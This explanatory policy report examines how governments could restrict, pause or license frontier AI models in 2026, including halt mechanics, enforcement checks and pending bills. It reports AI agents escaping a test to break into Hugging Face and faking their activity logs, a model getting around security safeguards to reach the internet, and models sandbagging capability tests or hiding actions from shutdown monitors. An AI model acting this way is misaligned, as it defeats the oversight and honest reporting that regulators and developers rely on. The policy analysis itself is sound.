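In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) explains that OpenAI sent the government names and officials gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems.

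OpenAI's safety framework did not require government approval of customers. The company had judged Sol, the strongest version, to be below the "Critical" level for hacking, though it also cited uncertainty about its tests as a reason for a phased release. Officials asked for a tighter restriction than the framework required, and OpenAI agreed.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after further testing by CAISI, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official denying this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions rest entirely with the companies and that the June executive order bars mandatory licensing.

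### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework on 3 August and did not publish it. An official acknowledged that it was not classified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with a handful of companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that other firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in September.

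Some of the scheme's terms have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which they hold it in a high-security environment and may have to limit their own employees' access. That would affect internal use, which disclosure laws barely cover. Models with published weights appear to fall outside the scheme, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

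### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, contains the fullest version of the argument. The argument is that the administration sets the standards, helps choose who gets a model early, influences when the public gets it, and has shown what can happen to a company that resists. Critics on the right agree. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls it "de facto" licensing.

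Companies have reasons to take part even without a threat. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the test for covered models is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model qualifies. Developers also benefit if they can influence which customers get early access. But companies also face a threat. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

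After 12 June Anthropic could not lawfully give its models to foreigners without a licence, so Commerce had imposed a licensing requirement in the strict sense on one company. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Its position was closer to that of Dominion Energy, which gave way to the NRC's draft order in 2001. Unlike OpenAI, however, Dominion knew which law the order would rest on and what inspectors would look for.

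The informal version lacks some of a licence's strengths. A company can release its model without a review if it is willing to bet that Commerce will not send another letter, and one that takes part has no published standard to meet. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, since a president could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other.

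### The case for acting

The best argument for the order is that nobody can recall a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily, because a government that waits for proof may act too late. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, foreign intelligence services could have used the model over the weekend while officials drafted a regulation.

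Anthropic had also supplied some of the justification. It had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. But Congress had not created such a power, so Commerce had few tools apart from a private letter. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to write a temporary stop power into law, as several bills would.

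Much depends on whether the weakness gave attackers anything new. Hoefer contrasts restricting any sensitive ability with restricting only those that adversaries cannot get elsewhere. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the order denied adversaries almost nothing, while defenders lost a useful tool. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in a letter of 3 August that sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order.

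A pause of a few days while CAISI checked the report would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days is harder to defend. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had found the same level of ability in other public models, and the government could have repeated that comparison quickly.

### How a reactor shutdown differs

Like Commerce, the NRC can stop an operator at once. The differences lie mostly in what the operator and the public can find out.

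| | NRC order to shut a reactor | Commerce's order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Technical limits in the licence and a general test of reasonable assurance of safety | None specific to AI models |
| Reasons given | The order must state its grounds | According to Anthropic, no specific details in the letter |
| Appeal | The licensee can demand a hearing and ask for immediate relief | No published process; a customer sued |
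| Conditions for restart | A written checklist, inspections and a panel's recommendation | Private negotiation, with a right to reimpose controls |

The nuclear procedure has its own failures. The NRC drafted an order for Davis-Besse but never issued it. Commerce stopped two models three days after their release, and Anthropic had both back online within three weeks, whereas FirstEnergy waited two years to restart its reactor. The AI case moved faster partly because Commerce skipped steps that protect the operator, and partly because a company can add a filter much more quickly than it can replace a reactor lid.

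The senators asked for parts of the process that were missing: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines, a route to appeal and criteria for lifting restrictions. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated bypass from a fixable weakness or an ability too dangerous to release. An NRC inspector can at least compare a leak reading with a written limit. CAISI can test a model, but Hoefer found no published standard linking the results to a restriction.

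The NRC sent its 2001 bulletin about cracked nozzles to the owners of all similar reactors, whereas Commerce wrote to one company. If the weakness in Fable 5 was serious, other developers needed to know whether their own safeguards had it too. Anthropic maintained that other models could already do the same things, in which case switching off two models did not reduce the danger.

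## What a halt order could stop in frontier AI

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company took them off the market within hours. Selling access is the easiest part of a frontier developer's work to stop, because every request passes through computers that the developer or its partners run. An order to stop the company's other work would require different people to act and different evidence that they had complied.

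| Stage | Who must act | How fast | How a regulator could check | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, or the data centre's owner | Hours | Job records, staff, visits to the site | Research, small experiments, further training of existing models |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The developer, sometimes a customer | Hours | Auditors with access to job records | Jobs too small to notice |
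| Internal use | The developer | Hours, once it has found every copy and agent | Usage logs, model fingerprints, staff | Research with an older model |
| Hosted access | The developer | Hours | A test account | Training and internal use |
| Partner clouds | The cloud company and the developer | Hours to days | A test account on each platform | Older and rival models |
| Released weights | Everyone who has a copy | Never completely | No practical way | Every existing copy |

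### Training runs and what follows them

Training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, so engineers can stop a run and later resume from the last copy with little lost work. OpenAI has stopped training more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of such ad hoc decisions.

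A developer may not own the data centre where it trains its models. In the licensing scheme that Smith sketched in 2024, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre and OpenAI would hold a separate one to train a model there, so an official could act against either. An ordinary halt order could also name both companies, which would help if the developer refused to comply.

After a halt order stops a training run, the last saved copy of the model remains and is already usable. Unless the order also covers that copy, the developer can start reinforcement learning on it the next day.

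Limits on pretraining have the same gap. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they met a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think later training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into AIs that match the best human AI researchers.

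Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise from outside. Much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' queries. A developer could pay another company to run its model on tasks, grade the results and send them back as training data. Fine-tuning can use so few examples that someone monitoring a data centre's total computing would not notice it.

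### Models the company uses itself

To stop internal use, a developer has to withdraw the model from its staff and from automated agents, some of which may be hours into a task. Anthropic recently took a milder step, delaying the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limiting its use while it strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

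Customers would not notice if a developer ignored an order to halt internal use, because they lose no service when it stops. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a check that would also suit a halt. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights of a model version. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and as many as 90 later, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could release a named version early in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a patched model to counter a harmful one.

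A regulator could use the same fingerprints to look for a halted model on the company's computers. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so an order that named only one version would be easy to evade. annawang's rule covers whole families of related models for this reason.

Even if a company fully complies with a halt order, it still has an older model that may be only slightly weaker, and all the code and data the halted model has already produced.

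### Models that customers use

An official can check whether a developer has withdrawn a hosted model by opening an account and trying to use it. The developer can also restrict a model more narrowly, such as by blocking one customer or one kind of request. The order must specify which models it covers, because the developer could otherwise offer a near-identical model under a new name.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models on their cloud platforms. A model may run there on machines the developer does not operate, so a regulator would be wise to send the order to the cloud company too. Cloud companies can suspend accounts and refuse to run a particular model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes this control as deployable today.

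A halt order that excluded only some users would be harder to enforce. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that identity checks work much better for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for everyday use, where software sends huge numbers of tiny requests. Anthropic ran into this problem when it had to exclude foreigners and ended up excluding everyone.

A regulator can order a developer to take released weights off its website and tell cloud companies not to run them, but neither order reaches the copies people already have on their own hardware.

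A halt order also has little force outside the country that issues it. Customers can move to a cloud company in a country with weaker rules, and rival developers abroad can keep training. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

### Four halts that regulators have tried

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an immediate, temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not serve Italians without handling their data, so it blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting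 to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI did not have to withdraw the model elsewhere or retrain it.

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI. The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, a small sum for a company of Meta's size. Meta complied anyway and also withdrew some AI features from Brazil. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to opt out.

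In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to ask the High Court to restrict X's use of European users' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. Within days, X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. By then it had been using the posts for about three months. X made the commitment permanent in September, and Grok stayed available throughout.

All three regulators relied on privacy law, which gave them power over personal data and local users but no obvious way to halt a model because of its hacking ability. None of them stopped an entire training run.

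California's Department of Motor Vehicles could stop Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, from running driverless cars by suspending its permits. On 2 October 2023 a Cruise driverless car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

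The suspension covered only driverless operation in California. Cruise could still test cars there with a human safety driver, and its driverless cars in other states kept running until the company paused them two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California. Because Cruise needed a permit, officials could keep its driverless cars off the road until it satisfied them, without going to court or finding a privacy violation. They could also see whether Cruise obeyed, because driverless cars are hard to hide.

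### Checking that training has stopped

From the outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that avoids some of this difficulty. During a pause, developers could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any other chips idle, so auditors would not need to judge which training jobs were acceptable. The auditors would work inside the companies with the access of a privileged employee, and would check that developers did not buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations.

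The group acknowledges that developers could weaken the pause by stockpiling training data beforehand, and that their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It considers auditors and government enforcement enough for a pause within the United States, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres to deceive them. Strong whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might even make the auditors unnecessary. However, California's SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection only to certain employees.

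Proposals for treaties between rival countries assume much less trust:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model, with visits to data centres, tracking of chips and identity checks on cloud customers. Nuclear inspectors can also detect traces of material at undeclared sites. Computation leaves no such residue, so the proposal would look for secret clusters through satellite images and energy use.
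- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds tamper-evident cameras and visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms. It would also treat implausible declarations as a warning, such as a large AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.
- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes software that analyses the code running on chips, and new chips designed to run models but not train them efficiently.

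All of these would work less well if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and exempt it if it had too few for a large training run, but several exempt sites together might have enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip to remain useful with small clusters, though training on thousands of ordinary consumer devices would defeat methods that depend on tracking AI chips.

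Cloud companies could watch for unusual activity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that they report customers who use more computing to run a model than its developer used to train it, unless they are authorised. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that dangerous use is unlikely to stand out from other heavy use. It also notes a claim that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and that customers with confidential work may not let the cloud company see what they are computing.

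Off-switches built into chips would be harder to evade, but they remain largely theoretical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that monitoring on every chip would be a government-mandated security weakness and might let the government watch all AI computing.

A regulator trying to stop one American developer would not need most of this equipment, because it could require the company's records of computing jobs and put inspectors on site. The inspectors would find it hard to tell whether the company's permitted work was improving the model it had been ordered to stop developing.

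### Why a six-week delay may buy only days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

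Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to the start of one training run delays a later milestone by two to three days, since that milestone also depends on everything else the company does in the meantime. The estimate assumes that research continues. Anthropic's staff can still look for better algorithms, run reinforcement learning on models they have already pretrained and use existing models to write code. If they find a better training method in December, the run that starts in January can use it and recover some of the lost time.

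AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. If progress resumes at its old rate after a pause, a 42-day pause delays capabilities by 42 days. If the developer catches up to where it would have been, the delay eventually falls to zero. The actual delay lies somewhere in between, and the article's author does not know where. The two-to-three-day delay in the AI Futures Project's model is 5% to 7% of 42 days, so the model assumes that Anthropic catches up almost completely.

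One reason is that AI already does much of the research. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate is rough, as METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Delaying pretraining would leave AI's help with research in place.

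Anthropic has also promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to achieve more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research, because the wait applies again to every new model. His median estimate is that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

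| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results only weakly confirm Lifland's.

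Nobody has tested these forecasts against a real pause. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. It could be much too low if progress soon depends on larger pretrained models, because reinforcement learning on the old ones would then give diminishing returns. Larsen and colleagues consider it unsettled whether progress will soon depend on larger models. The estimate also leaves out the security benefit that Amodei gave as the reason for the delay. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, it would still benefit from that work even if its capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

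Outsiders cannot easily tell how much changed inside Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. According to CyberScoop, METR and two other organisations now have staff-like access at Anthropic. They could answer the question from its computing records if they are allowed to see them and publish what they find.

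### One order against three models

Suppose a developer has one model in training, another in internal use and an older one on sale. Agents running on the internal model break into another company's systems, and a regulator with the necessary powers orders the developer to stop using all three models.

The developer can close its own hosted service by Monday afternoon, and its cloud partners can do the same by Tuesday. Inspectors confirm the closures with test accounts. Customers switch to older models or to a competitor.

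Halting the internal model takes more work, because engineers have to find every running agent, withdraw its passwords and check that it has left no copies of itself elsewhere. The danger comes from this model, so inspectors should begin with it. But if the order covered only the internal model, staff would switch to the one on sale and continue their work with nearly the same help.

Engineers end the training run within hours and save the unfinished model. Suppose the run was using 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle costs $2.4 million a day, or $33.6 million over two weeks. If the halt also covers a model on sale that earns $2 million a day, the developer loses another $28 million over the same period. The developer will ask to use the idle chips for something else, and the regulator has a reason to agree because that makes the halt much cheaper. But if the developer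 uses them for reinforcement learning on another model, the halt achieves much less.

The regulator could issue a narrower order that bans the internal model, cuts off internet access where the company tests its agents, and leaves the older model on sale. That would deal with the known danger at a fraction of the cost of a full halt, as long as the older model did not have the same fault. When the regulator has to decide, nobody may know whether it does. The US government faced the same uncertainty when it stopped drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

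### What a restart test would measure

A useful test for restarting a model depends on why the regulator stopped it. If users had found a way round its safeguards, officials could repeat the technique and count how often it still worked. Anthropic's new filter passed such a test in June. Passing shows that the developer has fixed the known weakness but reveals little about others.

For the internal model in the example, officials would want to know whether its agents could still escape from a test environment and whether the company's monitoring would detect an escape. Officials would have to run the model to find out, so a halt order should allow supervised safety testing.

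An unfinished model is the hardest case because officials can test the latest saved copy, but the model's abilities may change a great deal in the rest of training. Officials could make restarting training depend on better security or on test results at agreed points during the run, much as annawang would have developers submit successive versions for testing.

A company that wants permission to restart also has a reason to make its model look weak, and could train it to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project expects testers to detect this by training the model on the relevant tasks and seeing whether hidden skill emerges. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could distort a loss score too. A model that never produced the letter Z would score infinitely badly at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

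Even when tests are done honestly, officials must decide how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. To illustrate what a domestic AI rule might have to tolerate, the AI Futures Project uses a 1% chance per month that humanity permanently loses control to AI. It admits that this risk is enormous and that even this limit might be extremely difficult to meet. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science, but he would still give the government the power to stop a model.

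### What customers lose

Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives some evidence of how a sudden halt disrupts work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of them had probably regained access to ChatGPT.

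Customers rely on AI for much more in 2026 than they did in spring 2023, so a similar halt would probably hurt them more. A company whose software sends thousands of requests an hour to one model has to choose a replacement and check that its answers are acceptable before switching. A hospital or power company may not be able to do that safely in an afternoon. An order can allow for this by leaving an older model running, as the June directive did, or by giving essential services a few days to switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would have officials consider a move to a backup or an earlier version.

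Advance notice also gives attackers a few more days with the model, so a regulator would have to weigh the two harms each time. If a competitor's model has the same weakness, the danger continues when customers switch to it.

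## Proposals for a licence or a power to stop

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on export law to restrict Anthropic's models. Several proposals would give officials powers designed for AI, and they differ mainly in what officials could refuse. Under a full licensing system, officials could refuse to license a model. Some bills would let them reject only the auditor who examines it, and others would let a company go ahead until officials ordered it to stop. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills, and California had enacted only rules for auditors.

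### Licences for training and release

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. It never became law. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but would not require them to pass the tests.

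ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes tiered rules that become stricter as systems become more powerful. Smith's 2024 scheme divides licensing by stage, with separate licences for data centres, training and deployment.

An official can judge different things before training and before release. Before training there is no model to test, which is why a California committee dropped the sworn safety determination from SB 1047. An official could still refuse a training licence if the company had weak security or could not shut the model down. Before release she could test the model, but the company's staff and automated agents might already have been using it for months.

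Supporters of a full licence can point to two advantages over a power to stop. Under a licence, a company has to wait if nobody knows whether its model is dangerous, whereas a regulator with only a power to stop has to find evidence of danger before it can act. A licence also makes competitors wait under the same rule, while a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, in an Axios column quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), wrote that AI companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race.

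### Licensing the auditors instead

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the government license private inspectors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would create the post of under secretary of commerce for AI security.

Under one provision of the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not let the government reject it over a poor safety plan. Operating without a statement would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which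 is very little for a company of that size.

The bill does more about weak plans than SB 53 does. The under secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company might break the law by publishing a framework that promised to test "as appropriate". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A four-week breach could therefore cost $28 million, as much as the company gained by skipping the two-week test in the earlier example.

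Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The under secretary would license these verifiers after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and that their proposed methods were adequate. A verifier would have access to staff, unredacted records and systems, including those for internal use. At least every six months it would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the company could not negotiate the findings before officials saw them.

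The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge it. The developer could still release the model if the verifier found the response inadequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

Because developers hire the verifiers, they have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The bill counters this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it checked prove inadequately protected. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, so it has good reason to document the problems it finds.

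The assessments might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. The under secretary would have up to 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed.

Governor Newsom had signed two California laws about auditors by mid-November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state then recommended making independent testing compulsory, which suggests that SB 813 does not require it.

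### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

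The bill addresses some ways a developer could evade a halt. By default, the order would also cover models made by fine-tuning or merging the named model, and later models trained largely on the named model's outputs. The order would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate it, which could include a cloud company.

The procedure would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time.
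2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He has to hand over the information he relied on and show adequate evidence.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the secretary needs a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.
4. Every order states what would end it. If the developer asks him to lift it, the secretary must answer within 14 days.

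Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Commerce's June restrictions lasted 18 days. If this bill had been in force and had covered the two models, the restrictions could have begun and ended without a judge examining the evidence. Anthropic would at least have had a right to a hearing and written conditions for getting its models back.

Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might stop Commerce from repeating what it did in June. But the department could say it was concerned about foreign access to sensitive technology, not an imminent catastrophe, and keep using export law.

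A more basic weakness is that the under secretary may raise the bill's 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing than that to train. Section 8 would give the secretary no power over a model below the threshold, however dangerous it proved to be.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off users, suspend a single account and shut the whole system down. SB 53 requires none of this. This duty may be the most useful part of the House bill, because a government order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out.

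The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The model must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current cloud prices. At $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips would reach that figure in about 42 days. Because the threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it will grow as chips get cheaper.

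The homeland security secretary could give an order only after determining that one of four things had happened:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

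None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not say what a developer must show before restarting.

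Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. For a model that earns $2 million a day, as in the earlier example, the maximum penalty would be ten times its sales. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so if an order stopped all its products, disobeying might still be profitable until a court intervened.

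### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the Commerce Department's use of export law in June, but the bill fits neither case well.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and such a test is structured testing in any ordinary sense. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the isolated environment. That argument would work for red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the test was still running, since the agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

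If the exclusion did not apply, the government would have a good case. The agents did something OpenAI had not intended, and METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The bill does not require injury or financial damage for either kind of incident.

The bill covers only models that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models. The secretary could revise that definition by rule. In any case, an order would have come too late to stop this attack, because Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

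In June, researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but no covered incident had occurred, so the homeland security secretary would probably have had to wait for one before acting.

The FRONTIER Act does not exclude testing from its emergency orders, and it expressly covers development and internal use. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in if its models were above the computing threshold. But to stop the tests, the commerce secretary would have had to show that an attack with limited damage pointed to an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

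### California's November recommendations

In September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI law by 16 November. Kuang reports that Newsom asked for a requirement for outside evaluation, a way to require a kill switch, and wider incident reporting that would include loss of control. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who has long argued that governments should license private regulators.

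Under the recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom's announcement does not say whether a failed test would block a release. If it did, the testing requirement would work much like a licence.

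The state would also gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A developer could avoid that definition by having an employee approve each step. Compliance with a limit on how much AI speeds up research would be hard to measure, because METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Auditors could more easily check a rule barring staff from using a named model for research for a set period, because they could look for the model's fingerprint.

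These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A ballot measure would bypass the legislature. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed measure to create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier companies.

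Congress could block part of the programme. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, and from requiring state approval for training or release. Its list of forbidden subjects does not clearly include emergency shutdown orders, so California might keep that power but lose the tests it would need to decide when to use it. The bill would not affect general laws, including the one under which Bonta is suing OpenAI.

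| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | House bill, not law | House bill, not law | No legislation yet |
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | The state |
| What has to come first | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident | An emergency |
| Can it stop training? | Yes | Not expressly | Not settled |
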